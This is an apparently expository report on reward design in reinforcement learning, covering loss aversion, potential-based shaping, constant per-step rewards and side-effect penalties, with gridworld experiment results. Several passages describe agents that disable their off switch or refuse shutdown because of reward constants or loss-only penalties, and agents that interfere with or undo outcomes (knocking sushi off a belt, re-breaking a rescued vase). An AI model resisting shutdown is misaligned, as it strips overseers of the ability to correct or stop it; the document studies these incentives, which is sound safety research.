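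In the running example, G is worth 10 and the harm −20. If the agent holds G and gives it up, its reward is −10, and if it refuses, its expected reward is −20p. If it doesn't hold G, complying brings 0 and refusing brings 10 − 20p. Starting with G lowers the rewards for complying and refusing by 10 each, so the threshold is 1/2 in both cases.

With discounting, the terms no longer cancel completely. Each utility comes in with a plus on one step and a minus on the next, when rewards count for slightly less, so a fraction 1 − γ of it survives. If the run never ends, the return is

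−u(start) + (1 − γ) × [u(s₁) + γu(s₂) + γ²u(s₃) + …].

The bracket is the return of an agent that receives the utility of each state it enters. Multiplying it by a positive number and subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy comes out on top. For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and utility jumps from 0 to 10 on the first step and stays there. The reward for change is 10 once and then nothing. The reward for states is 10 on every step, with a return of 100, and a tenth of that is 10. (If the run stops after a fixed number of steps, the sum treats the last state as though it went on forever.)

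So a plain reward for change doesn't create a reference point.

### Weighting falls more than rises

Now suppose the designer multiplies every fall in utility by λ and leaves the rises alone. Without discounting, the return becomes

u(end) − u(start) − (λ − 1) × (the sum of all falls along the way).

The value of a run now depends on the path. With λ = 2, an agent that loses 10 and then regains it gets −20 + 10 = −10, although it ends up where it began.

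Suppose someone offers to swap G for something worth 12. If the swap takes one step, the agent sees a rise of 2 and accepts. If it has to hand over G first and receives the replacement on the next step, it gets −20 + 12 = −8 and refuses. Whether the agent trades therefore depends on the length of a step, which the designer may never have considered.

The same goes for threats. If the agent takes G on one step and the harm comes on a later step, it in effect codes the two separately, but if both happen on the same step, it combines them. The timing therefore determines whether the λ = 2 agent's threshold for "do not take G" is 1/4 or 1/3.

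Liu He (2026), in *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making*, gave a trading program this kind of reward. The program bought, sold or held an asset whose price followed a random walk for 200 days. Its basic reward was the change in the value of its portfolio, including cash, and Liu He multiplied any fall by a factor λ between 1 and 3. No value of λ made the program consistently profitable, as we should expect when past prices carry no information about the next move. Results were worse when λ was 2.5 or 3.

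The study didn't test whether loss aversion made the program keep its shares, and I see no reason why it would. Selling a share at the market price replaces it with equal cash, so the portfolio keeps its value and there is no loss to double. Holding the share does expose the program to losses. Prices in He's study moved each day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, so the average daily fall, counting rises as zero, was about 0.4. With λ = 2, the extra penalty for holding one share throughout the 200 days comes to about 80, ignoring discounting. If the designer computed the reward only once, at the end, the penalty would be about 5.6. Loss aversion about total wealth therefore gives this program a reason to sell. To produce an endowment effect, the reward would have to count losing the share as a loss even when cash replaces it.

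### A reference point fixed at the start

When a designer puts extra weight on any fall from one step to the next, the reference point moves with the agent. One step after the agent loses G, its reference point is being without G, so getting G back counts as an ordinary gain.

The designer could instead compare every state with the one in which the agent was switched on, and double any shortfall. The starting state is fixed for the whole run, so this reward depends only on the current state and is another state utility. If the agent loses G and then recovers it, its final state gets the same score as if it had never lost G.

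Comparing runs that started differently reveals the reference point. Suppose an agent started without G, acquired it, and now faces a demand to give it up. If its reference point is fixed at the start, giving up G only forgoes a gain of 10, while the harm counts as a loss of 40. The threshold is therefore 1/4, even though the demand is compellent. The threshold would be 1/2 if the reference point moved, or if it were fixed but the agent had G from the start.

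So two copies of the same program that hold the same things and face the same threat can give different answers because they started at different times. Restarting a program while it holds G would double its threshold.

### Potential-based shaping

If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches the end of a maze, it may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. But the agent may learn to collect the added rewards and neglect the task.

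Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives each state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The potential can be a poor guide to the task, and the optimal policies still stay the same. The proof is another telescoping sum. Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

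γⁿΦ(end) − Φ(start).

If the potentials are bounded and the run continues forever, the first term shrinks to nothing, which leaves −Φ(start) whatever the agent does.

We can say the same about individual actions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes the return of every run that starts in s by −Φ(s), so the new value is

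Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

This lowers the value of every action in s by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen (2016) adds, in slides on the theorem titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the identity holds for any policy the agent follows afterwards. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

A shaping term based on a potential Φ doesn't change the agent's threshold for giving up G, though it is easy to mistake for loss aversion. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the designer sets Φ = 50 whenever the agent holds G and 0 otherwise. Giving up G now brings an immediate shaping reward of −50. Keeping G forever brings 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 on every step, which also has a discounted sum of −50. The shaping term therefore lowers the value of both choices by the same amount.

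The plain reward for change is closely related. We can split it into a shaping term, with u as the potential, and a reward for the state the agent enters:

u(s') − u(s) = [γu(s') − u(s)] + (1 − γ)u(s').

An agent rewarded only with the first part would be indifferent between all policies. The second part makes it pursue u. So adding a plain reward for change to an existing reward, without the γ, does change the agent's goals somewhat. But it does so by giving the agent an extra preference for certain states, and that preference is the same wherever the agent starts.

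Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the optimal policy if we know nothing about the environment or the original reward. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that this remains true in many cases where we know which transitions are impossible, such as jumps between distant squares of a grid. The result holds if the agent might be able to control which of the possible next states it enters.

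They also describe a useful check, which compares the total rewards on two two-step routes with the same start and the same end. For a shaping term, the totals must be equal. In the swap above, the agent could wait one step and then trade directly, for a total of 0 + 2 = 2, or hand over G first, for a total of −8, so the reward that counts falls double fails the check. A plain reward for change gives 2 on both routes without discounting. With γ = 0.9 it gives 1.8 and 0.8, because the agent spends a step with nothing on the second route. That difference comes from the states along the way, so failing the check doesn't prove that there is a reference point, and we still have to vary the start.

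### Where the guarantee runs out

The proof works only if the leftover term γⁿΦ(end) vanishes. If the run can end, the usual fix is to set the potential of every final state to zero, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explain.

Suppose the designer forgets, and the run stops after three steps. An agent that still holds G at the end has lost only 13.55 of the 50, and the other 36.45 works as a bonus for ending up with G. Since the harm is only 20, the agent would now refuse to give up G even if the harm were certain. An agent that started without G would get the same bonus for taking it, and would also defy the deterrent demand even if the harm were certain. The mistake has therefore raised the value of G for both agents, without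 creating a reference point or an endowment effect.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee also holds when the potential changes during training, as long as each step uses the potential of s at the time the agent leaves it and the potential of s' at the time the agent arrives. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma describes how the guarantee can fail when a program learns from stored records of earlier steps, as many do. Suppose the potential for holding G has risen from 50 to 80, and the program updates the arrival term in an old record but not the departure term. Keeping G for one step then appears to earn 0.9 × 80 − 50 = 22, when it should earn −5 under the old potential or −8 under the new one. This makes G look too valuable, but again it does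 so for an agent on either side of the transaction.

The theorem is about optimal policies, and a program that is still training doesn't have one yet. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that for some common learning methods, shaping has the same effect as starting the program with Φ as its first estimate of how good each state is. Training can correct a bad first estimate, but a short run may end before it does.

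Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much this matters. They trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. The agents could see only nearby squares, and stepping into lava ended the run. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, except in final states, where it was zero. Stepping into lava therefore immediately raised the potential to zero. With straight-line distance, an agent halfway along received about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step toward the goal.

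Over a whole run, the shaping rewards for dying and for reaching the goal have the same discounted sum, so entering lava is never the best choice. Early in training, though, the agents with the wider view died in 53 percent of runs, compared with 23 percent for agents without shaping. Agents given a potential based on the shortest path around the obstacles died in 29 percent of early runs and learned the task faster than agents without shaping.

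On an easier grid, with a wall in place of the lava and a narrower view, 3 of 10 agents trained with the shortest-path potential went around in loops and never learned to reach the goal, while all 10 agents without shaping learned to reach it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward this potential gives on every step, even to an agent standing still. They added a constant to the potential, which turned that reward into a small penalty, but 2 of 10 agents still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

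A shaping term itself gives no reason to expect a reference point, even if training is unfinished. The part −Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so only the arrival term γΦ(s') can affect a choice. Even if an agent looks only one step ahead, the potential of 50 favors keeping G over giving it up by 45, and taking G over leaving it by the same amount. An undertrained agent may want G far too much, but the shaping term doesn't make it want G more when it already has it.

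### One-sided bonuses and penalties

A shaping term penalizes the agent for going back, but many ad hoc bonuses don't. Klassen quotes the best-known case, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point.

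This is the opposite of loss aversion. When an agent goes around a loop and returns to its starting point, its score rises and falls by the same total, R. If falls are weighted by λ, the agent earns (1 − λ)R per loop. With λ = 1, it earns nothing. With λ = 2, it loses R each time, so it avoids giving things up even temporarily. The bicycle program in effect had λ = 0, so it gained R each time.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar included such a bonus as a control. It used the same straight-line distances as one of their shaping terms but rewarded only progress. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned to reach the goal, and nearly all of their test runs ended in loops. Moving back and forth between two neighboring squares forever was worth about 2, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

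A one-sided penalty for giving things up does create a reference point. Suppose a designer wants a robot to look after equipment, and subtracts 10 from its reward whenever an item leaves its possession but adds nothing when an item arrives. Giving up G now lowers the robot's total reward by 20, while the harm still lowers it by 20p in expectation, so the robot refuses the demand "give up G" unless the harm is certain. Its threshold for "do not take G" stays at 1/2. This is the extreme case from the running example, with double weight on losing G and no extra weight on the harm.

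The robot would also be reluctant to borrow. If it had to return an item after an hour, it would accept the loan only if using the item were worth more than 10.

The penalty affects the arithmetic in the same way as the effort of handing something over, which doesn't count as a reference point. But a tester can remove the effort by having someone else carry G away. The penalty would still apply, because the reward function compares what the robot has now with what it had a moment ago.

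The designer can remove the reference point by turning the penalty into a shaping term with Φ = 10 for holding the equipment. With γ = 0.9, the robot gets +9 when the equipment arrives, −1 for each step it keeps it, and −10 when it gives it up. This also removes the extra incentive to look after the equipment. If the designer wants the robot to value having the equipment, they could reward each step in which it has it, without favoring a robot that already has it.

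An added reward can preserve the optimal policies without being a shaping term. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that this holds as long as every optimal action stays optimal and every worse action stays worse. Under that condition, the added reward can depend on what the agent does. The robot's penalty meets the condition when the chance of harm is below 1/2, since the robot would refuse anyway. When the chance is between 1/2 and 1, the penalty makes the robot refuse when it should give in.

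Their method corrects such reversals. At p = 0.9, giving in is worth −10 and refusing −18, but the penalty lowers the value of giving in to −20. The method would subtract slightly more than 2 from the value of refusing, so giving in would still have the higher value. This restores the threshold of 1/2 if the agent knows the values exactly, but in practice it has to use its own estimates. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very rare, Forbes and colleagues found that the corrected bonus worked better than the uncorrected one. Earlier methods with similar guarantees did not improve on the uncorrected bonus.

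These guarantees apply only to potential-based shaping. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models, which need not have that form. They can include penalties for stagnation, for example, which would push an agent away from its current state. The paper states explicitly that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

### Shaping when the other side also learns

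So far, the chance of harm has been fixed. A real threatener may also learn, and carry out fewer threats if the target never gives in. Each player's best policy then depends on the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extended the shaping theorem to stochastic games, in which several players act at once and their joint actions determine the next state. "General-sum" means that one player's gain need not be another's loss. This is typical of threats, since carrying one out usually hurts both sides. Each player i can have its own potential Φᵢ. At an equilibrium, player i cannot get a higher value in any state by switching policy. Shaping subtracts Φᵢ(s) from player i's value in state s under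 every policy, so the shaped game has exactly the same equilibria as the original.

Suppose the target holds G. It gets 10 if it refuses and the threatener does nothing, 0 if it gives in, and −10 if it refuses and is harmed. The threatener gets 5 if it obtains G, 0 if it backs down, and −3 if it inflicts the harm. If each side commits to a policy without seeing the other's, the game has two equilibria in fixed policies. In one, the threatener would punish any refusal and the target gives in. In the other, the target always refuses and the threatener never punishes.

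Shaping the target's reward with Φ = 50 for holding G takes 50 off the target's return in every case, so both equilibria remain. But the theorem doesn't determine which one the players learn. Early in training, the target gets −50 at once for giving in and only −5 for the first step of refusing. If it refuses more often as a result, the threatener may learn that punishing lowers its reward by 3 and gains nothing. The pair could then settle on refusal when, without shaping, they would have settled on compliance. I don't know of an experiment that tests this with threats. Lu and colleagues mention earlier work that used a shaping reward to help players learn equilibrium policies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so it is at least plausible that shaping can affect which equilibrium players learn.

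If it did, the target would rank outcomes the same way as before, and its refusal would be a best reply to a threatener that has stopped punishing, even though an observer might say that the target had become attached to G.

### Subtracting an average

Many training methods compare each result with an average, or with an estimate of what the agent usually achieves from its current state. Confusingly, researchers often call this number a baseline. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a closely related quantity, the *advantage* of an action, as Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected return from state s.

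If V(s) is 15, an action worth 12 has an advantage of −3 and an action worth 18 has an advantage of +3. Subtracting V(s) lowers both values by 15, so the gap between them is still 6. The negative advantage resembles the loss experienced by Kőszegi and Rabin's employee, who expected a large raise and got a smaller one. But the employee gives a shortfall more weight than an equal surplus, while the subtraction treats them the same.

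The subtraction also leaves the average direction of training unchanged. In a common family of methods, the program adjusts its policy π by making each action it tried more likely, in proportion to the return minus a baseline b. Averaged over actions, the baseline contributes

−b × Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = −b × ∇Σ π(a) = −b × ∇1 = 0.

Here ∇ stands for the effect of a small change in the program's parameters. The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so no adjustment can make them all more likely at once. The result holds as long as b doesn't depend on which action the program chose. Designers subtract a baseline because it makes training less noisy. (A training rule that reacted more strongly to below-average results than to above-average ones would be a different matter.)

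Shaping can turn the advantage into the agent's action values. If the designer uses the optimal value of each state as its potential, then Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The best action in every state has a value of exactly 0, and all the others are negative. If positive values are read as gains and negative values as losses, this agent can never expect a gain, yet it makes the same choices as an agent whose values are all positive.

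### What does a reward of zero mean?

In prospect theory, zero separates gains from losses, and the value curve bends there. The objective of an agent that maximizes its return has no such bend, so adding a constant to all its rewards doesn't change its behavior if the agent can't affect how long the run lasts.

If the agent can affect when a run ends, adding a constant to every step's reward matters, because the return counts everything after the end as zero. A constant c adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of a run that goes on forever. With γ = 0.9, that is 10 for a constant of +1 and −10 for a constant of −1. Designers often use the −1 deliberately. In one of the grid experiments in Klassen's slides, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, so it has a reason to hurry. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* warns that repeated bonuses can do the opposite, favoring longer runs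 or delaying the ending.

This matters when the demand is to accept shutdown. Suppose the agent's only other concern is the harm of −20. With +1 per step, it compares 10 − 20p for refusing with 0 for shutting down, so its threshold is 1/2, as it was for G. With +3 per step, continuing is worth 30, and it would refuse even if the harm were certain. With −1 per step, it would accept shutdown even without a threat.

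The constant gives the agent a reason to run whether or not it is already running, so resisting being switched off doesn't show that it is defending the status quo. If the same agent could choose whether to begin an extra run, it would again compare 10 with 0, and deterring it from starting would take just as strong a threat.

The designer can cancel the effect by giving the agent a final reward at shutdown equal to the discounted sum of the rewards it will miss. With +1 per step and γ = 0.9, this final reward is 10. The per-step rewards and the final reward together form a potential-based shaping term, with a potential of −10 in every state until shutdown and 0 afterwards, so the agent no longer gains by continuing or by stopping early.

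## What do penalties for side effects compare the world with?

A reward function usually describes a task and leaves out most of what the designer wants the agent to avoid. If a robot is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room, it has no reason to walk around a vase in the way. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then have to think of wet floors, scratched tables and everything else that might go wrong.

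An impact penalty covers such cases without listing them. It lowers the agent's reward in proportion to how far the world has moved from some comparison world, so the agent needs a reason to disturb anything at all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for a step as

task reward − β × d(s; b).

Here s is the state the agent has reached, b is the *baseline* state, d measures how far s deviates from b, and β is the weight of the penalty.

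Designers need a weight because many tasks require some damage. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a strict rule against irreversible actions would forbid it. A weighted penalty can let the robot break eggs for a large reward but still deter it from walking through the vase to save a few seconds.

According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), researchers on side effects use the baseline as a reference point for measuring impact rather than as a standard for judging performance. In this report, however, a baseline counts as a reference point only if moving it can change the agent's choice between the same outcomes. Some baselines meet this condition, and the agent's behavior in small test worlds shows how.

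### Three baselines

Suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and has now taken t steps.

- Under the *starting-state baseline*, b is s₀.
- Under the *inaction baseline*, b is the state the world would have reached by step t if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- Under the *stepwise inaction baseline*, b is the state the world would have reached by step t if the agent had acted as it did up to step t − 1 and then done nothing instead of its latest action.

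For example, someone switches on a robot at noon in a room with a clock. At 12:10 a visitor eats a sandwich, at 12:20 the robot moves a chair, and at 12:30 it picks up a book. Under the starting-state baseline, the robot is now penalized for every difference from noon, including the eaten sandwich and the changed position of the clock's hands. Under the inaction baseline, it is penalized for the chair and the book. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, it is penalized only for the book, since it was already penalized for the chair at 12:20.

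Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (*Conservative Agency*, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline. They point out that each baseline reflects a different assumption about why the world suits people. The designer may assume that people had already arranged things well when the agent started, that they would have done so if left alone, or that they keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does.

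"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues assume a special action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein instead proposed a comparison with the world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) that the two can differ, because an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there. For example, people may walk around a robot that stands still.

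Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent that compares only present states receives no penalty for delayed effects. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off the end and breaks two steps later. The vase is still intact just after the agent puts it there, so there is no penalty at that step. When the vase breaks, there is still no penalty, because it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step.

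The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what follows if the agent does nothing from now on. The agent makes one prediction from its current state and one from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later time. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later times, giving less weight to the distant ones. If V(k) is the value of the state k steps into the rollout, the rollout's value is

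(1 − γ) × [V(0) + γV(1) + γ²V(2) + …].

Let a state have value 1 while the agent could still save the vase and 0 once the vase has broken, and let γ = 0.9. If the agent leaves the vase where it was, the rollout is worth 1. If it puts the vase on the belt, the rollout is worth 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for this difference of 0.81 as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

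### Measuring the deviation

One way to measure deviation is to ask how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. Let R(s; y) be the reachability of state y from state s. If the quickest route takes n steps, R(s; y) is γᵣⁿ, where γᵣ is a discount factor for travel time, and if there is no route, it is 0. (When chance affects the route, R is the expected value.) The *unreachability* measure is

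d(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b).

With γᵣ = 1, the penalty applies only to irreversible changes. With a lower γᵣ, it also applies to changes the agent could reverse, because reversing them takes time.

The trouble with unreachability is that it reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change. Once the agent has broken a vase, it can break a hundred more for free. *Relative reachability* avoids this by counting how many states the agent can no longer reach:

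d(s; b) = the average, over all states y, of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two vases, which make four possible states. With both vases intact, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, so with γᵣ = 1 the deviation is 1/2. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the deviation is 3/4. Unreachability would be 1 in either case.

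*Attainable utility*, the measure of Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with achievable goals. The designer supplies a set of reward functions, and Vᵣ(s) is the highest return the agent could get from state s if r were its reward function. Then

d(s; b) = the average, over all r in the set, of |Vᵣ(b) − Vᵣ(s)|.

Both measures have the same general form, which Krakovna and colleagues call a *value-difference measure*:

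d(s; b) = Σ wₓ f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s)).

Each x is a source of value, such as the ability to reach a certain state, and wₓ is its weight. The summary function f makes the penalty loss-only if f(z) = max(z, 0) and two-sided if f(z) = |z|. Relative reachability is normally loss-only and attainable utility is normally two-sided, but a designer can use either function with either measure. Suppose the first vase is broken in the actual world and the second in the baseline world. Compared with the baseline, the agent has lost access to one of the four states and gained access to another, so the loss-only deviation is 1/4 and the two-sided deviation is 1/2.

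The designer therefore chooses the baseline, which sets the reference point, separately from the summary function, which determines whether gains count as well as losses.

If the task reward is a utility u and the penalty applies to changes in the same utility, both loss-only and two-sided penalties produce loss aversion. With a loss-only penalty, each unit above the baseline adds 1 to the total reward and each unit below it subtracts 1 + β, so λ, the weight of losses relative to gains, is 1 + β. With a two-sided penalty, each unit below still subtracts 1 + β, but each unit above adds only 1 − β. If β is 0.5, losses weigh 1.5 times as much as gains under the loss-only penalty and three times as much under the two-sided one. In practice the match with loss aversion is looser, because the penalties above measure what the agent could still do, which may have little to do with its task.

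### What agents did in four small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and deviation measures in gridworlds, small maps where an agent moves one square at a time. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which separately estimates the value of each action in each state. They trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000. Scores are averages over 20 random seeds, on a scale from 0 (undesired behavior) to 1 (desired behavior).

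For each penalty in each world, the researchers tried eight values of the weight β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best score. The score measured what the designer really wanted, which the agents couldn't observe. A designer outside the laboratory would have no such score to tune against, so a success here shows only that some weight works. A score of 0 is stronger evidence, because it means that none of the eight weights worked.

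The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

| World and desired behavior | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: leave a person's food alone | Failed | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Vase: rescue a vase and leave it safe | Succeeded | Mostly failed | Succeeded |
| Box: don't push a box into a corner | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
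| Survival: don't disable the off switch | Succeeded | Loss-only failed, two-sided succeeded | Not tested |

In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. With no penalty, the agent usually left the dish alone and scored 0.8. When either the relative reachability or the attainable utility penalty used the starting-state baseline, the agent scored 0. Eating the dish irreversibly changes the starting state, so the agent knocked the dish off the belt to stop the person eating it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The other two baselines prevent it, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway.

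Unreachability didn't cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent couldn't get back to the starting state whatever it did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's choices. In the Box world, unreachability scored 0 with every baseline. A box blocks the way to the goal, and pushing it in any direction is irreversible, so the agent got the same penalty for pushing the box into a corner as for pushing it somewhere it could still be moved. The agent took the shorter path, which meant pushing the box into the corner.

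In the Vase world, a belt carries a vase toward its end, where the vase will fall and break. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off. Under the inaction baseline, many agents took the vase off, collected the 50, and then put it back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and is penalized on every remaining step. If the penalty is 1 per step and 15 steps remain, keeping the vase safe brings a total penalty of 15. Putting it back soon reduces that penalty, and the agent keeps the 50 either way.

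All the two-sided penalties led to offsetting under this baseline, and so did loss-only relative reachability when γᵣ was below 1. With γᵣ = 1, the loss-only version left the vase safe. The agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off removed no options and there was nothing to offset. Loss-only attainable utility sometimes avoided offsetting, probably because its training had not converged.

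The vase also provides a test for a reference point. Suppose an agent is holding an intact vase and can keep it or break it. If the vase came from a shelf, it would be intact had the agent never acted, so breaking it departs from the inaction baseline. If it came from the belt, it would now be broken had the agent never acted, so breaking it returns the world to the baseline. The agent has the same two options in both cases, but its choice can depend on where the vase came from. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent keeps the vase in both cases, since doing nothing for one more step leaves it intact.

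### The off switch

In the Survival world, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless the agent disables an off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the loss-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the two-sided versions.

If the agent does nothing, it gets switched off and can achieve nothing more, so Vₓ(b) is 0 for every source of value x. If it disables the switch, it can still achieve things, so Vₓ(s) is positive and the difference Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s) is negative. A loss-only penalty counts this difference as 0, so the agent disables the switch without penalty and goes on to collect its reward. A two-sided penalty also applies to everything the agent can now do that it couldn't have done after shutdown.

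Turner and colleagues had chosen a two-sided penalty because they wanted an agent that would accept shutdown without having a reason to shut itself down. With the starting-state baseline, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty, probably because disabling it is irreversible and the switch worked at the start. The result also depends on how shutdown works. Krakovna and colleagues note that it doesn't hold in a similar test world where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

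Two-sided penalties also discourage improvements. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide while doing its job. The penalty gives the agent a reason not to use it.

An agent may also get around the penalty on gains. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review an argument by Armstrong about an agent that builds a second program to act for it. If the penalty counts only what the first agent can do, the second program can become powerful without adding to the penalty. This doesn't avoid a penalty on losses, because building a helper doesn't restore options the agent has lost. But a powerful agent may be able to change the world a great deal while keeping all its own options, so a loss-only penalty may not restrain it much either.

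### Attainable utility preservation

The method of Turner and colleagues, *attainable utility preservation*, combines the attainable utility measure with the stepwise inaction baseline. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return available under the auxiliary reward function i after taking action a in state s, the agent's reward is

R(s, a) − β × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing).

The division makes the penalty independent of the scale of the auxiliary rewards. It also makes β easy to interpret in the test worlds, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Ending the episode reduces every Qᵢ to zero, so the fraction equals 1 and the agent gets 1 − β in total. If β is above 1, this total is negative and the agent never goes to the goal.

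The auxiliary rewards don't have to describe anything people care about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, 30 by default, and found that five were enough to keep the agent from pushing a crate into a corner in one test world. They argue that a damaging action makes many different goals harder to achieve, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will often protect its ability to pursue the goals that matter.

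But with the plain version, the agent disabled its off switch, because the penalty compared actions only one step ahead. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is still running, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so waiting barely lowers its attainable utility. The penalty for disabling the switch at once is therefore only 1, before weighting. Comparing permanent operation with shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the paper's γ of 0.996. Inaction rollouts make this comparison, because in a rollout the agent that waits keeps waiting until it is switched off.

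Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent got rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and its side effects were the disturbances it caused to green cells, which its reward ignored. The researchers measured these side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have existed without the agent, so the measure itself used an inaction baseline.

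This time they used a single auxiliary reward, which a small network had learned from random exploration. In one simple building task, the agent caused 28 percent of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty. In a more crowded version, it caused 63 percent and earned less reward. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, it caused 39 percent and earned 11 percent more reward. In a task that involved removing cells, it still caused three quarters of the side effects.

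Turner and colleagues also tried a simple penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. It prevented side effects well in the three tasks where nothing moved by itself. Where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered around and usually got no reward. So the starting-state baseline also caused trouble in this larger world, but here the agent failed at its task rather than interfering with someone's meal.

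### Delayed effects and offsetting

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that an agent should keep its options open because people may later want it to do something else in the same place. They gave the agent extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. Breaking a vase lowers this reward because a future task might involve putting flowers in it. Turner and colleagues (2022) support this reasoning in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* with a model in which the agent learns its true objective only after it has begun to act. The agent's best policy in this model trades off the stated reward against the ability to achieve a range of future tasks.

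Rewarding future tasks directly brings back interference. If a person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer complete tasks that involve it, so the agent has a reason to take the sushi away. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, and ran it from the start of the episode. Suppose the agent could reach a future goal in n steps from its current state and in m steps from the state the baseline policy would have reached. In a world without chance, the agent's credit for that goal is the smaller of γⁿ and γᵐ.

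With γ = 0.9 and m = 3, the agent can earn at most 0.73. It earns 0.59 if its own distance is 5 steps, and still earns 0.73 if its distance is 1 step. Because falling behind the baseline reduces its reward and getting ahead doesn't increase it, the method gives the same incentives as loss-only relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

This allowed them to define interference exactly. The extra reward creates an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero, some other policy earns more than the baseline policy. The cap removes this incentive, because the baseline policy always earns the full γᵐ for each goal and no policy can earn more.

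The proof covers only worlds without chance. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten. The agent should let the visitor do so on that visit and avoid breaking the vase itself on the other nine. So it has to compare its actions with what would have happened on that particular visit, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to make that comparison outside a simulation.

In the Sushi world, exact versions of the method interfered once per episode without the baseline policy and never with it. When a neural network approximated the method, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. In the largest world, an agent with no extra reward caused three side effects per episode, and the agent using the approximation still caused about one.

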